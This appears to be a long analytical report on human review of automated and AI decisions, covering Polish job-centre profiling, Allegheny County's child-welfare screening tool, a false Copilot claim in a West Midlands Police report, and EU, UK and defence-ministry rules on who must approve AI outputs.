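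Later outcomes suggest that the screeners had good reasons. Social workers offered services to more than half of the families they visited in that band whose scores had been understated, compared with 15 per cent of the other families investigated in the band. This check does not rely on the model's estimate of the right score, but it covers only the families that screeners chose to investigate.

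Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. Outside the top band, the difference between how they treated overstated and correct scores was less clear. Even in the mandatory group, more than half of the families labelled by mistake were investigated.

The screeners could have produced these results without noticing the fault. They had heard the call and could open the underlying records, which still showed the correct history. Anyone who gave weight to that information would have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. The researchers suggest that screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. Rejecting a bad score protected that family but did not fix the faulty database query, which would continue to distort other families' scores.

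The corrected scores are also an imperfect standard. A family with a true score of 17 and a displayed score of 18 counts as wrongly labelled, though the two scores represent little difference in estimated risk. Some recalculated scores also used details that had changed after the call, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. If an investigation caused such a change, the corrected score could partly reflect the screener's decision. The researchers expected these changes to affect scores less than the false zeros did.

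The screeners took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its launch, but chose different ones. Among reports whose corrected score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. The share of investigations that ended without services fell from 63 to 56 per cent. This is consistent with better choices, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

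### Race, disability and later versions of the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked whether screeners followed the tool more readily for some families than others. After the launch, the share of reports investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, it rose for both, and slightly more for white children. It did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. By contrast, research they cite found that judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

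A later, less favourable analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that the Allegheny tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher risk scores for households with disabled residents, according to the AI Incident Database's summary in *Incident 502*.

The two findings can both be true because they concern different stages. Suppose the tool labels 20 per cent of reports about Black families as mandatory and 10 per cent of those about white families, and screeners reject a third of the labels in each group. The remaining shares are about 13 and 7 per cent, so the ratio is still two to one. Screeners who reject the same share of labels in both groups pass on any disparity in the scores. To reduce it, they would need to reject a larger share of the labels in the group whose scores are too high, and they could do that fairly only if they knew which scores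 were too high.

Allegheny County introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018. According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. Removal is a decision by public institutions, so it is only a rough measure of harm to the child. If those institutions treat similar families differently, accurate predictions of removal will reproduce the difference.

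The county's official evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), used other measures. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Both measures are useful for judging screeners because neither depends on agreement with the score, but the second would miss a child whose mistreatment nobody reported again.

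The tool remains in use, according to the county's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which describes it as a support for professional judgement. The study of the fault covers only the first 17 months, when screeners had previously been trained to decide without a score. It raises the question of whether people hired later would behave the same way, but its data cannot answer it.

### Why the reviewers behaved differently

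| | Polish job centres | Allegheny County hotline |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer knew besides the result | Job-centre records and a short interview | The call, the family's full records and earlier practice without a score |
| What it cost to reject the result | A written justification and a logged change | A supervisor's approval for mandatory labels only |
| Who examined the case afterwards | Nobody, unless the person found a way to complain | A social worker if the county investigated, and a judge before any removal |

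Both systems made it harder to disagree with the software than to agree, so extra work alone cannot explain the difference, but the kind of extra work may matter. An Allegheny screener took a doubtful case to a supervisor, who then shared responsibility for the decision. A Polish counsellor worked alone, writing a justification for officials who had not met the person concerned and might read it months later.

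The reviewers' own knowledge probably mattered more. Allegheny's screeners had decided which reports to investigate before the tool existed, and could assess a family without it. Polish counsellors had no comparable view of who belonged in profile II, because the category was introduced with the software and the law did not set out how to assign it. They could tell that someone needed training, but not that the formula had put that person in the wrong profile.

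Neither reviewer answered directly to the person affected. In Poland, the counsellor answered to supervisors and the ministry, and it took an ombudsman and a court to question the scheme. Allegheny County published its evaluations and disclosed the fault, so outsiders could question it, but this alone does not give a family a way to contest its score. Later in the county's process, a social worker can close a needless investigation after a stressful visit, but if a screener wrongly dismisses a report, nobody may look at the child again until another person calls.

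### How to read an override rate

Like the approval rates for coding agents, the Polish override rate of 0.58 per cent does not by itself prove that approval was nominal, because a low rate could also mean that the software was rarely wrong. The share of errors that counsellors corrected was at most the override rate divided by the error rate, and it was lower if any of their changes were wrong.

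| Share of profiles that were wrong (illustrative) | Largest share of errors that counsellors could have corrected |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 3% |

The true error rate for Poland cannot be calculated because there was no agreed standard for a correct profile. The law required help to suit the person's needs, while the formula aimed at fixed proportions. The audit office's findings and the complaints from job centres make an error rate below 1 per cent hard to believe. These findings and complaints, together with the four-minute interviews and staff's fear of penalties, are good evidence that approval was often nominal.

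A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because screeners could have reached Allegheny's 34 per cent rate for mandatory labels by rejecting them at random. The rejection rate for mistaken labels, 43 per cent, is more useful evidence. If a quarter of all labels were mistaken, for example, screeners rejected 31 per cent of the correct ones, 12 percentage points less. Some rejections of correct labels may also have been sensible, because screeners had to consider recent investigations and the county's limited staff.

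An agency can collect this evidence without waiting for a fault. It could give a random sample of cases to a second official who has the full file and enough time but cannot see the software's result. The rate at which that official disagrees with the software estimates its error rate, and the agency can check how many of the disputed results the first reviewer had changed.

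## The false football match in West Midlands Police intelligence

The Polish counsellors and Allegheny screeners reviewed results from software built for one task and knew which results had come from it. In Birmingham, the police treated a false statement from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, as an ordinary fact.

The statement ended up in a police report about a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, held in Birmingham on 6 November 2025 without Maccabi's supporters. In a statement to MPs published in Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police*, Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, said Birmingham City Council had banned the supporters on the advice of its safety advisory group, a panel of local bodies that advises on event safety. The group had acted on a recommendation by West Midlands Police.

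According to the police report, Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that the two clubs had never met. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, he said in evidence published by UK Parliament.

### Who could have stopped the error

In British policing, a gold commander sets the strategy for an operation, a silver commander plans how to carry it out, and bronze commanders each run one part of it. Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, told MPs in a letter how the false match had moved through this command structure.

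On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The manager knew the answer came from Copilot and could have looked for a match report or fixture list. The force's dedicated football officer had also searched Google, but Guildford does not give the result or say whether anyone compared it with Copilot's answer.

The silver commander received the Copilot result by email the same day and noted it in his plan. He had it for seven weeks before the advisory group received it in writing. As Mann pointed out, if the force believed Maccabi had played in London, someone should have asked the Metropolitan Police how the club's supporters had behaved there, and that call would have exposed the error. The Home Secretary asked Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, to examine the case. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions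 to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) found that the force had spoken only to Dutch police about policing the club's supporters.

The intelligence manager, a specialist, told commanders about the match in a spoken briefing at the first gold meeting, on 17 September. They had little reason to doubt such an unremarkable fixture. A new gold commander told MPs that he took over on 17 October (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The plan he inherited already contained the match.

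The intelligence bronze commander might have caught the error but did not help prepare the written report. Cooke found that some of the report's contents had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, so the force had not properly validated them. But sending the claim about the match through that structure might not have helped, because the intelligence manager had supplied it.

The silver commander wrote the report, and Cooke says the most senior level of the force approved it. This approval was the closest thing to an approval gate. The approvers had a finished document, which stated the false match near the beginning without mentioning Copilot.

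The advisory group received the same document for its meeting on 24 October, and anyone there could have looked up the fixture. The group's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that the group had not challenged the police enough, though the committee accepted that members would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation.

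Hill describes how findings lose their qualifications as colleagues pass them on, and this case fits that account well. The qualification lost here was that the match came from a chatbot. The intelligence manager could have treated it as an unchecked answer, but the advisory group saw a statement from the police.

### How much the false match mattered

The advisory group first advised the ban on 16 October, before it had considered the written report. Cooke reviewed recordings of the police's oral briefings on 7 and 16 October and found that neither contained the false match. The match therefore did not persuade the group at that stage, although it was already in the silver commander's plan. Cooke believes that the report's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. The group considered the report on 24 October, when it was supposed to look at the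 question afresh, and only then could the report have influenced it directly.

The false match was also weak evidence against Maccabi's supporters, because the sentence about it did not allege any violence. The error may have done the most harm by hiding better evidence. Mann told MPs that Maccabi's last match in Britain was actually at Chelsea, with 3,000 of its supporters present, and that the club had played at Stoke before that. The police could have asked what happened at either match.

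Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report, and the other seven concerned disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. According to the report, Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police told the inspectors that a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown one Maccabi supporter into a canal. The report also said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, while the Dutch commanders said 1,200.

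Copilot may have contributed to these errors too. Cooke connected only the West Ham match to Copilot, but the Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. The committee did not specify which errors came from the AI and which from officers. A review by the national football policing unit called the force's assessment of Amsterdam the "tipping point" in its decision to recommend a ban, so if Copilot supplied part of that assessment, it did more damage than the invented match alone suggests.

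The police also made mistakes that did not involve AI. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led them to give too much weight to evidence that fitted what they already expected of Maccabi's supporters. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. The force consulted the local Jewish community only after recommending the ban, and it never declared a critical incident, a step that should have brought closer scrutiny. The Home Affairs Committee added that the police had played down the threat to the visitors, despite intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves.

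Jacques (2026), in *West Midlands Police chief constable retires amid criticism*, reported that Cooke found that false intelligence from AI "was used to justify the ban". Cooke's letter supports a narrower conclusion, that the AI error was one of several inaccuracies in a report the police wrote after the group had first advised the ban. A correct fixture would probably not have changed their recommendation.

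### What the chief constable answered for

Guildford gave MPs two wrong explanations of the false match. On 1 December 2025 he said it came from "social media scraping", not from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told them the force did not use AI and the match had come from a Google search. He also told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, but another interviewee told them plainly that Copilot was the source.

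Guildford says he learned about the Copilot search on 9 January. He wrote to MPs three days later to correct his evidence and apologise. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that nobody had told him before he gave evidence on 6 January and concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. But others in the force already knew, and MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks earlier. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

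On 14 January, the day of Cooke's letter, the Home Secretary told the Commons that she had no confidence in Guildford but could not sack him, according to West Midlands News. He retired two days later, blaming a "political and media frenzy". His departure followed criticism of the whole operation, so the AI error alone cannot explain it.

The elected police and crime commissioner, whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, had told MPs in November that accountability for the ban rested with the advisory group. The committee found that he had appeared to put defending Guildford first. The police, the advisory group and the council each had a part in the decision, so each could blame the others.

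In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, notified Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member that they were under investigation. IOPC (2026) reports an indication that Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct. Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report, and the officer allegedly failed to ensure its accuracy. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The allegations are unproven, and the notices may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

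The investigation therefore covers both the staff member who allegedly ran the searches and those responsible for checking the result. If only the staff member is punished, the outcome will look more like a moral crumple zone, although that person had far more control over the error than Elish's definition allows.

### What changed in police rules on AI

West Midlands Police has since barred the use of AI in similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Former WMP chief constable investigated for gross misconduct* (2026). The ban may have less effect than it appears to, because the Home Affairs Committee saw evidence suggesting the original Copilot search was already unauthorised.

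The inspectorate's final report instead recommended that the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, extend its guidance on intelligence to cover AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). Chief constables would have to put strong quality checks around any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI. New guidance for safety advisory groups, due by the end of 2026, would ask members to declare any use of AI and have a person verify whatever it produced. These recommendations rely on people admitting that they used AI.

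### Whether checking means doing the work again

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Relins and Birks doubt that human verification can work for this kind of AI. They accept human review of narrow AI, such as a tool that produces a risk score. The reviewer can decide whether the score makes sense without repeating the calculation, by adding information the tool lacks, such as the circumstances of the case.

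Relins and Birks argue that this division of work fails when a general-purpose model writes the analysis itself. To find a mistake in it, a reviewer must either already know the right analysis, in which case the model was unnecessary, or work it out independently, which repeats the work the model was meant to save. An organisation therefore cannot fully have both the time savings and meaningful oversight. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for particular police tasks.

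The first half of their argument needs the caveat that a narrow result makes review possible but does not guarantee it. The Polish counsellors also had a narrow result to review, and they hardly ever changed it.

Checking a claim can be much easier than finding it. Compiling a report on a club's supporters might take days, but checking whether one match took place takes minutes. An approver could require a source for every factual claim and sign only if each source supports its claim. The approver must read the sources, not just check that the report cites them.

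Checking a sample of a report's claims is less reliable than checking all of them. Suppose a report contains 40 factual claims, each takes three minutes to check, and checking a false claim always reveals that it is false. If k claims are false and the approver checks m claims at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is 1 − C(40 − k, m) / C(40, m), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n.

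| Claims checked | Time needed | Chance of finding an error if 1 claim is false | Chance of finding an error if 8 claims are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 minutes | 12.5% | 69% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 25% | 92% |
| 20 | 1 hour | 50% | 99.8% |
| 40 | 2 hours | 100% | 100% |

The West Midlands report contained eight false claims, so checking a sample of its claims for half an hour would probably have shown that it was unreliable. If a report were accurate except for one invented match, a sample of the same size would miss the error three times out of four. An approver can therefore reject a bad report after checking a sample, but needs to check every claim that matters before approving one.

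The false match supports source checking more than it supports Relins and Birks's argument. A reviewer could have discovered that West Ham had played someone else without redoing the risk assessment. The error survived because nobody looked up the match, so the case is not evidence that a careful reviewer would have missed it. Source checking would also have caught the error even if nobody knew Copilot had been used, which is an advantage over a ban on AI or a duty to declare its use.

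Relins and Birks are more persuasive about the report's lack of balance. A reader could confirm every sentence about Maccabi's supporters and still not discover that the police had played down the threats against them. Finding such an omission means going back through the underlying intelligence. Cooke's inspectors collected about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people, which is close to doing the work again. But the published evidence does not show that Copilot wrote the overall assessment, so the case does not directly test Relins and Birks's claim about AI-written analysis. A one-sided report by a human analyst would be just as hard to check.

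They also warn that an output's stakes can change as it moves through an organisation, as happened here. A search for an old fixture would have seemed trivial on 5 September, but by 24 October the answer was in a report on whether to exclude a club's supporters. A rule requiring approval only for high-stakes uses of AI could have missed the original search.

Source checking also depends on people keeping their original records. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police on 1 October took handwritten notes, turned them into an email eight days later and threw the notes away. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said, even after interviewing people on both sides of the call.

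## What European law requires of the person who approves

Even while ending its profiling scheme, the Polish government maintained that a counsellor took the final decision on each profile. Such a claim can determine whether a system is lawful, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes alone. An organisation that relies on an approver must therefore be able to show that this person really took part in the decision.

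### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this right as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never objects.

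There are three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must still be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The organisation must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

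If an official really makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply. The organisation then needs none of the exceptions and does not have to give the claimant the article's safeguards, so it has a reason to overstate how active its reviewers are. If their approval is nominal, the claimant gets neither human judgement nor the protections meant for people who go without it. The article does not define how much human involvement is enough, so courts must examine what happened in each case.

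### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

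The case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The Court was worried that protection would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally could not explain it because it did not have the details. Article 22 therefore still covered the score, even though the bank was involved at the end.

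Under this test, a low override rate like Poland's is more useful evidence, because a score that decides nearly every case has a determining role even if it is accurate.

However, in this case one organisation calculated the score and another used it. An agency that does both already has the information it needs to explain its decision, so the Court's worry about a gap applies less to it. It is therefore uncertain how far the ruling covers a score that an agency produces for its own staff. The Court also did not ban scoring. According to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), it left the German court to assess whether German law contained a valid exception.

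### How judges examined Uber's reviewers

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts because it concluded that they had committed fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the drivers lost a significant part of their income. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the results, and the first court to hear the case accepted this.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated, according to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* adds that the judges rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

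The ruling depended on the facts of Uber's reviews, so it does not set a minimum reading time or number of refusals, but it does show that a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a review step. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay the drivers €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The staff who had carried out the reviews did not have to pay.

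### What an overseer must be able to do under the AI Act

Article 22 concerns individual decisions, whereas the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates how companies build high-risk AI systems and how organisations use them. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use or because it is part of a product covered by Annex I. In the Act, the "provider" is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

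The current text of *Article 14*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

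Article 14 then lists what the system must enable an overseer to do. The examples in the table apply the list to the benefits office.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | The official knows that the system often misreads irregular wages, and notices if refusals suddenly double |
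| Stay aware of automation bias | The official practises on past drafts that were convincing but wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The official knows whether a score of 82 is a probability of fraud or a ranking |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The official can award a benefit that the system proposed to refuse |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | The official can halt the day's drafts without losing any claims |

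The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so what an overseer needs will vary between systems. The provision on automation bias is the hardest to rely on, because in the Commission's hiring and lending experiment a warning did not stop professionals from following a biased model. Article 14 requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum rate for catching errors.

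Nor does Article 14 require an approval gate for most high-risk systems. Monitoring by a supervisor who can reverse the results may be enough.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 requires human approval of matches from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

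Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 40 out of 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm only 16 of them. If the second checker copies the first, all 40 will get through, which is why it matters that they check separately. Two checkers will also reject more correct matches than one would.

The second check is not required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The exemption has to come from the law, so a police force cannot exempt itself. But legislators can remove the check in fields where a mistake can do serious harm, as when a false match led to an arrest in Detroit.

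The European Commission's *Article 26*, on deployers' duties, contains a different check for police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect. They must request authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, in advance or within 48 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to the search. They do not need authorisation to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the crime.

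### What deployers owe their overseers

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An employer fails in this duty if it assigns oversight to a trainee who has no authority to refuse a draft. It arguably also fails if it gives an experienced official more drafts than they can review, because the official then lacks support. Their signed approval does not excuse the employer in either case.

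Article 26 does not require the deployer to record an approver's name for each output. agentliability-eu's online guide *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements* says deployers must appoint "named persons", but Article 26 refers only to "natural persons". Recording names would still help a deployer show that it had assigned oversight properly.

Organisations often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart that names the person in a post doesn't show whether that person has been able to refuse anything.

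Some of the duties in Article 26 also concern what happens before an output reaches the person who approves it. Deployers must make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them. An official who signs drafts could rarely do any of this alone.

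### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed Articles 14 and 26 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Now |
| AI Act duty to support staff's understanding of AI | Now, in a weaker form |
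| Articles 14 and 26 for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for high-risk systems in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use before those dates | 2 August 2030 |

Before the change, most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be covered only if their design changes significantly. This exemption also covers new copies of an old model, so a private company could begin using an older design after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements.

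The Omnibus also weakened a duty that was already in force. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, but now they must take measures to support that literacy and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An approver may therefore receive a short course now, while the stronger duty to give overseers competence and training starts at the end of 2027 at the earliest.

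The postponement does not affect the GDPR, so a benefits office cannot rely on it to justify nominal approval. A claimant can already argue under the GDPR that decisions approved this way are solely automated.

### Military and national-security systems

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes (Article 2(3)), as Constantin (2026) explains in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, since a system that a defence ministry shares with a civilian agency is not exclusively military.

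However, Article 14's requirements for the overseer's abilities and Article 26's staffing duty do not apply to a system that only selects military targets. Other law and defence ministries' own rules determine whether an officer must approve each target. Constantin points out that a European AI company that objected to a military use could rely only on its contract.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

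The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version on 5 February 2026. Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, determined the decision.

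This wording states explicitly what the Amsterdam judges had to infer. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for British public bodies by London's local-government innovation office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that human review must be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture.

EU and UK law differ more in how they treat a decision that fails the test. Such a decision is unlawful in the EU unless an exception applies, while the UK generally lets software make significant decisions alone, provided that the organisation informs people and lets them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The UK keeps stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, for which an agency needs the person's explicit consent or a specific legal basis that meets a public-interest condition.

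A briefing on the bill, published by the UK Parliament, criticised this change. According to the briefing, human involvement does not solve every problem but does provide a safety net, and the government's benefits department had cited it as a key safeguard when using software to look for fraud. The new law has the advantage that an agency can automate decisions lawfully without pretending that its reviewers make them, but people may have to challenge a wrong decision themselves, after it has already harmed them.

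Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define whether human involvement in certain cases counts as meaningful. *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, advises organisations to watch for such regulations. They could set a useful minimum standard, but a government could also use them to classify a quick signature as meaningful involvement.

Under separate rules, police can omit the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A purely symbolic review could pass this test if the reviewer had the chance to reject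 the result.

### A caseworker who signs 200 recommendations a day

A caseworker who signs 200 AI recommendations on benefit claims in an eight-hour day without breaks has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. None of these laws sets a minimum time, so this average alone is not enough to tell whether the signatures meet their requirements.

In one office, the caseworker sees a score and a recommendation but cannot open the claimant's file. She needs a manager's consent to refuse to sign, and she follows the recommendation in 199 cases out of 200. A court would probably consider her approval nominal.

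In another office, she spends one minute on each of 160 routine renewals and eight minutes on each of 40 proposed refusals, for the same eight hours in total. She reads the file before each refusal, can contact the claimant, and can award the benefit on her own authority. Her signatures on the refusals would have a good chance of meeting the legal requirement.

The legal position of the renewals is less certain. A decision in the claimant's favour still has a legal effect, so a renewal that the approver looks at for only a minute might count as solely automated under Article 22. An EU agency could avoid the problem by relying on a law that authorises automatic renewal and contains suitable safeguards, which would be a form of system approval.

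| Law | Facts that help the signature count | Facts that count against it | Who answers if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | She weighs the file and can change the outcome | The recommendation settles almost every case | The office, and possibly another organisation that calculated the score |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, once they apply | She has training, authority and support, and the software lets her override it | She cannot interpret the output, or her manager prevents her from overriding it | The provider for the system's design, the office for its staffing and use |
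| UK Act | Her own judgement makes a real difference to the decision | Profiling largely determines the result | The office, which must supply the safeguards or stop if the law forbids automation |

The table's entries for the AI Act concern whether oversight is adequate, because the Act does not make a decision's validity depend on who signed it. They apply only to high-risk systems.

### Who is liable when the approval was nominal

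Under the GDPR, the benefits office is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. A controller must follow the regulation's principles and be able to show that it does. The office therefore cannot rely on the caseworker's signature alone and would need evidence of what she saw, how long she spent on each type of case and what happened when she disagreed. Since the SCHUFA ruling, an outside body that calculates a decisive score may also have to answer for that score if it is itself a controller.

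Under the AI Act, liability depends on where the oversight failed. If the software has no way to reverse a recommendation, the provider has breached Article 14. The office would then have a contractual problem with its supplier as well as a regulatory one, as agentliability-eu points out. The same guide puts the fine for breaching Article 14 at up to €15 million, though the Act raises that limit to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover if that is more. If the software works but managers punish staff for using the override, the office has breached Article 26. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that a deployer can also take on a provider's duties if it meets criteria in Article 25.

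The caseworker would normally be neither a provider nor a deployer. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses a system "under its authority", and she uses it under the office's authority. If she signs without reading, the office is still accountable to the claimant and the regulator.

These rules place legal duties on organisations but do not stop an employer from disciplining the person who signed, so they protect approvers from only part of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In the West Midlands case, the police watchdog is investigating individuals under misconduct rules, which are separate from the GDPR and the AI Act. An approver facing discipline could still use Article 26, once it applies, to argue that the employer never provided the training, authority or support the job required.

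## Defence ministries that name an accountable officer

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so defence ministries largely decide for themselves who must approve AI. The rules in New Zealand, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States all make senior officials responsible for AI, but only New Zealand's require a senior official to approve an AI tool's output before staff can use that output.

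### What the senior official approves

New Zealand's Ministry of Defence, a civilian body separate from the armed forces, wrote its guidance on generative AI in April 2025 and released it in *Response to Your Official Information Act Request* (2025). Staff need the agreement of their Deputy Secretary, a senior manager, before they put ministry information into an AI tool, and again before they use the tool's output for ministry work. They must also check the facts to a reasonable standard. The guidance does not specify whether one approval can cover a series of outputs, but its plain wording describes output approval.

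This was still the ministry's policy on 31 October 2025, when it released the text. By then it had approved Microsoft Copilot Chat for staff and was updating the guidance to reflect that, so the approval requirement may have changed since.

The US Department of Defense approves systems rather than their individual outputs. Its Directive 3000.09, last publicly updated in January 2023, requires a senior review of certain autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon under review before formal development. Before the armed forces can field it, the policy under secretary and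 the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

The directive also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level varies between weapons and situations. People must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but the directive does not require anyone to approve each target.

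The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers far more than weapons. It requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of an AI project and after any material change that alters the risk. The risk rating determines who must approve the use. Uses rated critical need approval from the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases from ministers. Those rated major need approval from a body that oversees the whole of defence, while those rated moderate or minor are approved within the part of the ministry concerned. Each part of the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for its processes but does not have to approve individual outputs.

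The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) require an identifiable official to be accountable for the actions, outcomes and decisions of AI-enabled functions. This Accountable Officer must document and accept a system's risks, limits and controls, and make sure that people control it in a suitable way. The officer chooses the form of control, which can range from direct human oversight to machines working with other machines. The settings carry a 2025 copyright date, but Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported them as a new release on 19 March 2026.

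| | Who must approve | What they approve | When | Who can waive the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | A Deputy Secretary | Entering ministry information and using the output | Before each step | No waiver stated |
| Australia | The Accountable Officer at that stage | The system's risks, limits and controls | Throughout its life | No waiver, but the officer chooses the controls |
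| United Kingdom | Anyone from a local manager to a minister, depending on the risk | A use of AI | At the start and after material changes | Nobody named, but teams can adapt rules they cannot meet |
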